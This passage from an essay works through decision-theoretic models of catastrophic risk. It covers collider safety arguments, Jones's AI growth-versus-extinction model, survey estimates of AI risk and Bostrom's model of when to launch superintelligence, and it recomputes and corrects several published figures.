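If the observations alone were not enough, the safety of RHIC depended on how far people could trust the physicists' reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a safety report never gives the probability of disaster. It gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for "the argument is sound". Then

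P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and even if it is flawed we think disaster has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

The risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. For a world of 6.5 billion people, the expected deaths rise from about six to about 6,500. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so lowering the reported figure further would hardly reduce it. Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at the European laboratory CERN, once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at its Large Hadron Collider, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).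 No human argument is reliable enough for anyone to take such a number at face value.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that medical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of their papers if all the journals were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. The supernova argument takes about thirty steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of error overall. Bomb designers made a serious mistake of this kind in 1954, when they neglected the contribution of one form of lithium to the Castle Bravo test. They expected a yield of four to eight megatons, but the bomb yielded fifteen, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

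The case for RHIC also had a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, five years after the machine started running. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody is left to observe a planet that has been destroyed. Even if such disasters were common, all observers would live on the planets that had survived. The problem is worst for the collapse of empty space, since no one could see it coming. Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for this by using estimates of when planets form, and still put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year.

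How much this matters depends on the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, and nobody knows how to estimate that chance. Ord and colleagues calculated how low it would have to be for the Large Hadron Collider's risk to be acceptable. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it bold to assume the chance was that low without further argument.

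Part of such an argument was already available, at least for strangelets. A strangelet disaster would remain unlikely even if one step were mistaken, because four separate conditions would still have to hold. If each had a 1 in 100 chance even when the report was flawed, and the chances were independent, the probability of disaster would be 10⁻⁸. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the expected deaths from this source would be about 0.07, not 6,500. But one error in the underlying theory could affect several of the conditions at once, so assuming independence may understate the risk.

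Several arguments that would not all fail together are therefore better than one. Mangano and Steven Giddings took this approach in their 2008 review of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that microscopic black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have made dangerous ones that stopped inside the Earth, yet the Earth has survived. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than it will last anyway, or similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praised this structure but still wanted people from outside physics to assess the remaining risk.

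They also answered the complaint that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Because there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do that, not dropping it is just as likely to be fatal, and the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the complaint is even weaker for AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. For the same reason, the correction for hidden errors matters much less for AI. It can raise an estimate of one in a billion to one in a million, but in the example above it would leave an estimate of 10% almost unchanged.

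### Whether a shared risk is worse

Kent assumes in his calculation that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of as many people as that chance would kill on average. He defends this by appealing to risk aversion, and Ord and colleagues assume it too. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney had shown in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that this assumption conflicts with another attractive idea, that people should share risks fairly.

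Suppose two plans each carry one expected death among two people. Under the first, a particular person dies for certain and the other is safe. Under the second, each runs an independent risk of one half. The second plan seems fairer. It leads to no deaths with probability 1/4, one death with probability 1/2 and two deaths with probability 1/4. If only the number of deaths matters, someone who prefers this plan must also prefer an even chance of no deaths or two deaths to one death for certain, which means counting the second death for less than the first. With larger numbers, someone with the same attitude would prefer a 2 in 100 million chance of killing six billion people to the certain death of 120. Someone averse to catastrophe must do the opposite and count each further death for more.

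Most people seem to prefer avoiding catastrophe. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* reports a survey that asked whether it is better to lose one unidentified person out of N for certain or to expose all N people to independent risks of 1/N. A majority of the answers showed aversion to catastrophe. Everyone can have the same 1/N chance of death under both plans as long as nobody knows who the victim will be, so this preference is not quite a choice against fairness.

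The conflict between wanting equal risks and fearing a catastrophe is sharp only if we judge a plan solely by how many people die. In *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, Keeney and Robert Winkler later distinguished fairness in the risks people run beforehand from fairness in who ends up dead. If these count separately from the number of deaths, a person can consistently want equal risks and fear a catastrophe. Neither kind of fairness gives a reason to object to a risk that threatens the whole world, since everyone runs the same risk and meets the same fate. Whether anyone agreed to run that risk is a separate question.

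The best reason to treat a shared risk as worse is that extinction leaves nobody to recover from it, whereas Bernoulli's State could lose thousands of infants and make up the numbers within a generation. Kent roughly estimated the loss of future generations at 10¹⁷ lives, assuming ten billion people at a time, each living a hundred years, for the billion years the Earth may remain habitable. If these lives count as much as any others, the supernova bound allows an expected loss of 2 billion lives instead of 120, and the limit he derived from the rules on radioactive waste falls from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² a year.

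Many people reject this step. On the person-affecting view, we should judge a choice by what it does to people who exist anyway, and someone who is never born has lost nothing. Kent admits that it is hard to say who bears the loss. He notes that the British radiation rules protect future people as well as present ones, but those rules cover people who will exist and might fall ill, so they do not settle whether it would be bad for there to be no future people. He suggests asking instead whether it would be far worse to kill everyone than to kill almost everyone. The number of immediate deaths is nearly the same in both cases, so anyone who answers yes must care about something beyond those deaths.

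Counting future lives can also favour taking the risk. Kent acknowledges that an experiment might lead to a discovery that saves an enormous number of people. By his figures, if research at RHIC lowered the chance of extinction from other causes by more than 2 in 100 million, the collider would be worth running even if its own risk were as high as the supernova bound allows.

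## Charles Jones's model of growth against extinction risk

Compton's limit and the collider bounds left out the experiments' possible benefits. AI's promised benefits are too large to leave out, and the Stanford economist Charles Jones built a model that includes them. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he imagined an AI that makes people richer much faster than usual but might kill everyone, and worked out how long society should keep using it. An economics journal published the paper as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

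Like Bernoulli, Jones compares expected values, but he treats a year of life as worth more to someone who can consume more, rather than counting every year equally. Each extra dollar of consumption adds less value than the one before.

### When to switch the AI off

Suppose the AI raises consumption per person at a rate of g a year and carries a risk of δ a year of killing everyone. If society runs it for T years, humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), and consumption grows from c₀ to c₀e^(gT). To keep things simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that survivors then consume the same amount forever. Let u(c) be the worth of a year of life at consumption c, with death counting as zero. Society then chooses T to make

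e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

as large as possible. The size of the population and the discount rate multiply every option by the same amount, so they do not affect the choice.

Running the AI for one more year costs a chance δ of losing u(c). In return, consumption grows by gc, and this is worth gc × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of a little extra consumption. It pays to continue as long as the gain is larger than the loss, so society should stop when

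u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left side, which Jones calls v(c), is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, so v rises until it reaches g/δ and the AI is no longer worth its risk.

Jones put v at about 6 for the United States today, because the usual estimates value a year of life at around $250,000 and consumption per person was around $40,000. He set g at 10%, five times the American average over the past 150 years, and δ at 1%, a number he admitted was "completely made up". With these values g/δ is 10, so society should run the AI until the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 10 years of consumption.

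How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists often describe this with a number γ, which also measures risk aversion. If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic and v is 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. v reaches 10 when ln c is 4, which means consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10% a year, and the chance of extinction along the way is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. If γ is 2, v is 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when c is only 11/7. If γ is 3, v is 6.5c² − 0.5 and reaches 10 even sooner.

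| γ | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 2.25 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2.4% |

The rows for 1, 2 and 3 agree with Jones's table, which rounds the risks to 33%, 4% and 2%. The row for 1.5 follows from the same formula and matters because many economists think the true value is close to 1.5. That much curvature is enough to cut the 40 years to about eight.

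If the AI is twice as dangerous, with δ at 2%, g/δ is 5. The value of a year of life starts at 6, already above that, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever γ is. This result is sensitive to the starting value. In a later paper Jones put consumption per person at $56,000, which would lower the starting value to about 4.5. With logarithmic utility, society should then run the more dangerous AI for five years and the less dangerous one for 55.

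### Why risk aversion matters so much

When γ is 2, the value of a year of life is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so greater wealth can raise it by at most a sixth. When γ is 3, the ceiling is 6.5, and greater wealth can raise the value by at most a twelfth. A gain that small cannot justify a large risk of losing everything. Logarithmic utility, which Bernoulli used for money in 1738, has no ceiling, so a large enough increase in wealth can justify almost any gamble.

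The contrast is even starker across different levels of annual risk. With γ at 2, society should never accept a total risk above about 5.4%, whatever the annual risk, and with γ at 3 the maximum is about 2.9%. With logarithmic utility, the total acceptable risk rises as the AI gets safer, because society keeps it running for longer. At an annual risk of 0.1%, society should run the AI for 940 years and accept a 61% chance of extinction.

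Nobody knows γ exactly, but running the AI for too long is a worse mistake than stopping too early. If society stops after 4.5 years and utility is really logarithmic (γ = 1), it gets 8% less expected utility than it could have had. If it runs the AI for 40 years and γ is really 2, it gets 23% less than it could have had, and 22% less than if it had never switched the AI on. A society unsure of γ should therefore stop early.

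### Longer lives

In Jones's second model, society either adopts the AI permanently or never uses it, and adoption carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. Jones discounts the future by a further 1% a year. He calculates the break-even risk for an AI that raises growth to 10%, and for a "singularity" in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. He does each calculation twice, once with mortality unchanged and once with mortality cut in half, which would double life expectancy to 200.

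| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, infinite consumption is hardly better than 10% growth. It raises the value of a year of life from 6 to 7, which would justify a risk of one in seven if the economy would otherwise not grow. But ordinary growth would produce half of that gain anyway, in discounted terms, so the break-even risk is one in fourteen.

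Longer lives have a much larger effect because the ceiling does not limit their value. The loss from extinction and the gain from medicine can both be counted in years of life, as Bernoulli counted the losses and gains from inoculation. Halving mortality lowers the discount rate on future years from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future a third more valuable. That alone justifies a risk of about one in four. If γ is 2 and the AI doubled life expectancy without raising growth, the break-even risk would still be about 26%, so the faster growth in Jones's table adds only about three percentage points.

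These high figures depend on two generous assumptions. The first is that AI doubles life expectancy. If it only cut mortality from 1% a year to 0.9%, adding about eleven years, the break-even risk would be just under 10%. The second is that people who refuse the AI never get the longer lives any other way. If safer research would produce the same medicine ten years later, then, leaving growth aside, the longer lives would justify a risk of only about 4.5%, or about 2.4% if the delay were five years.

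Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the risk worth accepting. When Jones lowered the discount rate in the case of infinite consumption, with mortality unchanged and γ at 2, the break-even risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1%, since society had more future to lose. With mortality cut in half, it rose from 30.4% to 91.2%, because the birth rate is held fixed and lower mortality therefore makes the population grow faster forever. In another of Jones's examples, the same number of people are born every year and there is no discounting. Doubling their lifespans then doubles the population, and someone who wants to maximise total welfare should accept a risk of up to 50%. On a person-affecting view, neither the 91.2% nor the 50% figure gives people alive today a good reason to take the gamble, because most of the extra years go to people who do not exist yet.

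Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse and would want lower limits on the risk. The pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024) tried several ways of including this in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*. Harsimony supposed that AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year and found break-even risks from 8% to 52%, depending on how much each extra person counts when there are already many. One figure in that range, 36%, is unreliable because it comes from setting today's population to 1 and taking the logarithm, which is 0, so the people alive now are worth no more than extinction. The 8% figure is for the most risk-averse version, which uses the actual population.

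### Spending to reduce the risk

Jones treated the danger as fixed in his first paper, but in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) he asked what reducing it would be worth. He started from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a risk of death that he put at roughly 0.3%. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head.

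In his baseline case, Jones assumes a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Half of that risk is beyond anyone's control. Spending a full year's GDP on safety would remove half of the rest, with diminishing returns after that. Counting only people already alive, Jones found that it was best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and in about a third of the simulations it was zero, usually because the risk was very small or hard to reduce.

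The baseline figure of 15.8% of income is too high by Jones's own valuation. Spending that much for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income. He values the remaining life of an average American ten years from now at about 120 years of consumption, so reducing the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only 0.4 years' income. Even removing the whole 1% risk would be worth only 1.2 years' income. The March 2025 draft seems to mistakenly count only one year of spending as a cost, while counting the risk reduction from all ten.

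If all ten years count, the baseline case justifies no spending, and spending is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the best share is about 8% of GDP a year. In Jones's case with a modest concern for future generations, the corrected cost still justifies spending about 5% of GDP at a risk of 1%. His general point that a society facing a serious risk should spend heavily to reduce it therefore still holds, but at a risk of 1% it no longer follows from self-interest alone.

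### Growth without AI, and pauses

In the first model, the economy permanently stops growing once society switches the AI off. Tom Houlden, who commented on the paper, tested what happens if growth continues at 2% a year without AI. In a nearly logarithmic case, the best length of time to use the AI fell from 37 years to 15.

There are two reasons for this. The AI now gets credit only for the eight points of growth that it adds, and extinction destroys a future that would have become richer anyway. With logarithmic utility and a discount rate of ρ, the stopping rule becomes

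v(c) + 0.02/ρ = (g − 0.02)/δ.

With Jones's numbers, the right side is 8. This gives 15 years of use at a discount rate of 4% and ten years at 2%, while at 1% society should never start. If γ is 2, the 4.5 years of use in Jones's table fall to zero at any discount rate below 7%. Adding ordinary growth therefore greatly shortens the period of use in the simple model, and leaving that growth out is hard to justify.

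Houlden also modelled a pause before society uses the AI. He assumed that the AI would raise growth to 30% a year and that its annual risk started at 1% and fell by about 10% for every year of pause. At first he found that a pause was worthwhile only if γ was close to 1, and that with stronger curvature the best pause was zero. In August 2025 he reported that, because of an error, his code had selected a choice that was better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall. After correcting it, he found that pauses were worthwhile in cases where he had previously found that they were not.

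With γ at 2, the best pause is about fourteen years at a 2% discount rate and about five years at 4%. People who get little from extra wealth lose little by waiting for it. But they also gain little from using the AI, so even the fourteen-year pause raises expected welfare by only about 1% compared with starting at once.

The value of a pause depends mostly on how fast the risk falls while society waits, which nobody has measured. At Houlden's rate, the risk takes about seven years to halve. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, fitted a model to the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. In that model, a laboratory that put all its computing power into safety research could halve the risk every 2.9 months, almost thirty times as fast. Gan describes this as a scenario rather than a measurement.

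### Whether faster growth can be safer

Waiting can increase the chance of catastrophe if the danger comes from being in a risky period. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) suppose that the annual risk of catastrophe depends on how advanced technology is. The total risk then depends on the annual risk at each stage of technology and how long that stage lasts. If a dangerous stage carries a risk of 1% a year, the chance of catastrophe is 18% if the stage lasts twenty years and 9.5% if it lasts ten.

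In their model, stopping is the worst plan, because a world that stays forever at a stage with any fixed annual risk will eventually be destroyed. Humanity can survive in the long run only if the annual risk falls towards zero at later stages, and in that case moving faster along the same path makes it safe sooner. If the risk never falls far enough, a catastrophe is certain at any speed.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why the risk might fall. As people get richer, they have less use for extra consumption and more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Annual risk first rises with technology and then declines. In their main model, this gives humanity a chance of surviving only if γ is above 1, the same curvature that makes Jones's society cautious about AI. In their illustration, with γ at 1.5 and a present risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe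 forever. A sudden ten-year jump in technology would raise this by about 0.7 percentage points.

That gain is small, and it applies only if everything speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the tools and policies that make technology safe improve on a fixed schedule. If technology alone accelerates enough, catastrophe becomes certain where humanity might otherwise have survived. Speeding up AI while safety research stays at its old pace looks more like this example than like their main model. The main model also assumes a planner who chooses the best safety policy for everyone, whereas AI companies compete with one another.

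A further problem arises if the danger comes from taking each new step, not from the time spent at a given stage. In Jones's example, consumption grows 55-fold in 40 years at a total risk of 33%. If the economy grew at 20% a year instead of 10%, consumption would grow that much in 20 years. With the risk still at 1% a year, the total would fall to 18%. But if the danger lies in building each more powerful system, society has to build the same systems either way, and the total stays at 33%. It could even rise if developers who hurry test each system less carefully. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of speed on this kind of risk is uncertain. In the newer version of their paper (2025), they argue that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may well be high.

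AI probably carries both kinds of danger. A model already in use could cause a catastrophe on any day, and training a stronger one creates a system whose behaviour nobody yet knows. Gan points out that slowing down prolongs the first danger by months and leaves the second unchanged, unless people use the extra time to make the systems safer. In Gan's scenario, going at full speed has a 75% chance of leading to catastrophe. A laboratory that does safety research first and then develops its models at the usual pace, up to a year late, can reduce that chance to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Spending the year serving customers instead gives no such protection.

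### Estimates of the probability of catastrophe

All these models require an estimate of the probability that AI will destroy humanity, and the available estimates come from asking people. The largest survey that Jones cites went to around 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, of whom 2,778 replied in the autumn of 2023. Depending on the question's wording, the median answer was a 5% or 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

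Only 15% of those invited took part, so worried researchers might have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, gives good reasons in its *FAQ* to doubt that this explains the result. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, the group paid participants, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so a small group of activists can't be the source of the number. But this also means many of the answers came from people who had hardly considered the question.

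More recent forecasts estimate the danger at different speeds of progress. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

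| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Some forecasters doubted that a catastrophe would ever reach this scale, because they expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into acting.

These figures are not directly comparable with the researchers' 5%. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity leaves most people alive, so extinction should be less likely. The researchers' question also covered humanity's permanent loss of power, which might kill nobody. Neither survey measured exactly the risk in Jones's model, which is a catastrophe that kills everyone.

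People who work on preventing such disasters give much higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median answer was 25%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Most of them had presumably chosen their work because they already thought the danger was large. Some said they put the chance of extinction alone much lower, in one case below 10%.

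Discussion does not seem to close the gap. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, most of them "superforecasters", put it at 0.12%. Their strong records on questions such as elections or wars are some reason to trust them, though nobody has a record of forecasting extinction.

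If γ is 2 and AI speeds up growth but doesn't lengthen lives, Jones's break-even risk is 4.9%. The sceptics should then go ahead, the worried experts should refuse, and the median researcher, who puts the risk at 5%, should be almost indifferent. If AI would also double life expectancy, the break-even risk is 29%, and even someone who puts the risk at 20% should accept it.

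## Nick Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

In Jones's model, longer lives could justify a much greater risk than faster growth could. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes longer lives the main benefit in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Bostrom, well known for warning about human extinction, still thinks superintelligence could kill everyone. But he finds that people who want to go on living should often accept a high risk of this, because without superintelligence they will die anyway.

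Bostrom compares building superintelligence to dangerous surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as some opponents do. A patient with severe heart disease is unlikely to die on any particular day, but the risk adds up, and without an operation he can expect to live only a few more months. The operation might kill him or give him many good years. In reply to the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom says one could equally claim that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

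Bostrom's comparison to a surgical patient suits an old or sick person better than a typical one. His patient has months to live, while the average person alive today has about 40 years. The average person therefore has more to lose from a failed operation and more time to wait for a better surgeon.

### The 97% rule

Bostrom gets the figure of 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years, on average. If a launch kills everyone immediately with probability p, it raises life expectancy when

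(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, so p < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

Bernoulli found his break-even risk of 10.6% in the same way. Bostrom's limit is much higher because eliminating smallpox would have made the average life about 12% longer, while superintelligence makes it 35 times as long in his model. The limit would rise to 98.6% if life after a successful launch were also twice as good, and fall to 33% if medicine added only 20 years of life.

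Bostrom calls 1,400 years a conservative figure, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. The figure is conservative only if superintelligence can cure ageing and everyone gets the cure. One commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got the cure; the average lifespan would then rise by about four hours.

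The case against delay rests largely on the people who would die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.76% of the 8.2 billion people alive. Suppose an immediate launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone. If waiting a year lowered that risk to 19.4%, people would have the same chance of living to see a successful launch as if it happened now. So a delay can save more of the people now alive than die during it, even if it makes superintelligence only slightly safer. A delay that achieves nothing does lead to more deaths, provided that superintelligence would have saved the people who die while waiting.

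### Waiting for safer AI

The 97% rule compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom next assumes that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year, and asks how long to wait. Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year. A person has an 80% chance of surviving an immediate launch. Waiting a year cuts the risk to 18%, but in Bostrom's model 2.5% of people die during that year, so the chance of living to see a successful launch is 0.975 × 0.82, still almost exactly 80%. If the risk is 50% today, waiting a year raises the chance from 50% to about 54%, so waiting is clearly worthwhile.

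In general, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400) and r is the rate at which the risk falls. If safety never improves, r is zero and the formula gives 97% again. If the risk falls by 10% a year, it gives 19%, and if the risk halves every year, 3.4%. Here are some of the waiting times in Bostrom's table.

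| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

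The table above corrects one of Bostrom's figures from 14.3 years to 31.4, after a commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* spotted the mistake. The best wait is short when safety research is very fast, because the work is soon done, and often also when it is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk so little. Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily.

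These figures have a more serious problem. To keep the mathematics simple, Bostrom gives everyone the same 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, whatever their age. That would mean about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times as many as his own figure of 170,000 a day implies. Most people die old, so far fewer die during a short wait. With the true death rate of 0.76% a year, and the risk falling by 10% a year, the formula gives a launch threshold of 6%, not 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is about eleven years instead of eight months. The best wait would actually be a little shorter, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. The 97% rule is unaffected, since it depends only on the average remaining life of 40 years.

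### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds time preference. If people discount future years at 3% a year, a launch with a fixed 50% risk is no longer worthwhile. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the same discounting lengthens the best wait from 8 months to 2.6 years.

Better lives have the opposite effect. If life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, the 2.6-year wait falls to zero. But even if the new life were infinitely good, launching immediately would be right only if the risk were below 34%, because people who want to reach a wonderful future also want to be sure of getting there. Time preference can favour an earlier launch when the improvement is large, since impatient people want the better life to begin soon. This also makes the error in the death rate matter less. With the true rate, the best wait in this example is about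 two and a half years.

Finally, Bostrom allows for risk aversion. He assumes that the value of a life is proportional to the number of years (discounted and adjusted for quality) raised to the power 0.74. The exponent comes from health economics, where estimates usually fall between 0.65 and 0.85. It implies less risk aversion than a square root, or a power of 0.5. Without discounting, it implies that a person should accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double the rest of their life, which many people would surely refuse.

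The next table combines all three changes. Each entry gives the best wait and the risk that remains at the launch.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | now, 5% | now, 20% | now, 50% | never |
| 1% | now, 5% | 4 days, 20% | 4.4 years, 48% | 32 years, 58% |
| 10% | now, 5% | 1.1 years, 18% | 8.4 years, 21% | 12.5 years, 21% |
| 50% | 4 months, 4% | 2.3 years, 4% | 3.6 years, 4% | 4.2 years, 4% |
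| 90% | 7 months, 1% | 1.2 years, 1% | 1.6 years, 1% | 1.8 years, 1% |

Some of the risks that remain after these seemingly moderate waits are enormous. If the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year, people should wait 8.4 years and then accept a 21% chance that everyone dies. However, Bostrom's refinements lower the highest acceptable risk from 97% to about 61% when the only choice is between launching now and never launching.

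### How d'Alembert's objections change the limit

D'Alembert's objections about timing and gambling made little difference to the case for inoculation, because its benefit came early. They matter much more in Bostrom's model, where the danger comes on launch day but most of the extra 1,360 years lie centuries away, as in d'Alembert's lottery of long lives.

The following limits depend heavily on how people value years of life. They compare 40 years for certain with a chance of 1,400, and are illustrations rather than measurements of anyone's preferences.

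| How a person values years of life | Calculation | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 1 − 40/1,400 | 97% |
| Square root of the years | 1 − √40/√1,400 | 83% |
| Logarithm, ln(1 + years) | 1 − ln 41/ln 1,401 | 49% |
| 3% yearly discount, no risk aversion | 1 − (1 − e^(−1.2))/(1 − e^(−42)) | 30% |

In Bostrom's model, 40 and 1,400 years are averages, and some people die much sooner. Allowing for this leaves the square-root limit at 83% but raises the logarithmic one from 49% to 52% and the discounted one to 44%, because people who might die next year anyway have less to lose. The logarithmic limit is also arbitrary because it depends on the unit of time. Without the allowance for early deaths, counting lives in months instead of years lowers it from 49% to 37%.

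Discounting has the largest effect. With fixed spans, the limit falls from 67% at a discount rate of 1% a year to 14% at 5%. A person who discounts at 3% and also values the discounted years by their square root should accept a risk of at most 16%, or 25% if the spans are averages.

So d'Alembert's objections can bring the limit down into the range of risks that people expect. The AI researchers' median of 5% or 10% is below all these limits, but the median of 25% at the February 2026 summit on existential risk is above some of them. People could disagree about how to value years and still reach the same decision about inoculation, but they can't with AI. These limits also apply only to a choice between launching now and never launching, and someone who can wait for safer AI should usually insist on a lower risk.

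### The old, the sick and the poor

The number of years people have left also varies widely around the average of 40. At a 3% discount rate, someone with 60 years left should accept a risk of up to 17%, and someone with ten years left up to 74%. Bostrom acknowledges that this puts people's interests in conflict. The old and the sick have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch, while the poor and the miserable have more to gain. He argues that a policy that gives extra weight to the worse off should favour an earlier date.

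Bostrom notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, despite being younger, so their youth does not weaken the argument. He also rejects the view that seventy years make a full life and that more years add little, because he thinks extra years seem less valuable mainly when people imagine spending them in poor health. That view would favor waiting longer, since the young could lose a lot in a failed launch and the old would gain little from a successful one.

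Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value additional life, but it also means they value the life they have left, which a failed launch would take from them. Many also care about their grandchildren, who have far more years to lose. Bostrom replies that the young care about their grandparents too, so the two concerns may roughly cancel out.

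### Fast development, then a short pause

Bostrom's practical conclusion depends on when safety research works best. Before superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and must guess how the eventual one will behave. Once they have a system that is ready to launch, they can test it directly and use it in their research. Bostrom expects the risk to fall quickly for a few months, then more slowly as the easier problems are solved.

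In one of his scenarios, the capability arrives in five years and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% after that. The table gives the best launch date, counted from today. In the last column, people can also bring the capability forward, even to today.

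| Risk if launched today | Capability arrives in five years | Capability can be brought forward |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 5.8 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 6.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 7.2 years | 7.2 years |
| 95% | 10.0 years | 10.0 years |

If the initial risk is 20%, hurrying brings the launch forward by four and a half years and raises the risk at launch only slightly, from 9.4% on the normal schedule to about 10.5%. The difference is small because 1.3 years of work with the real system reduce the risk more than five years of work without it. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

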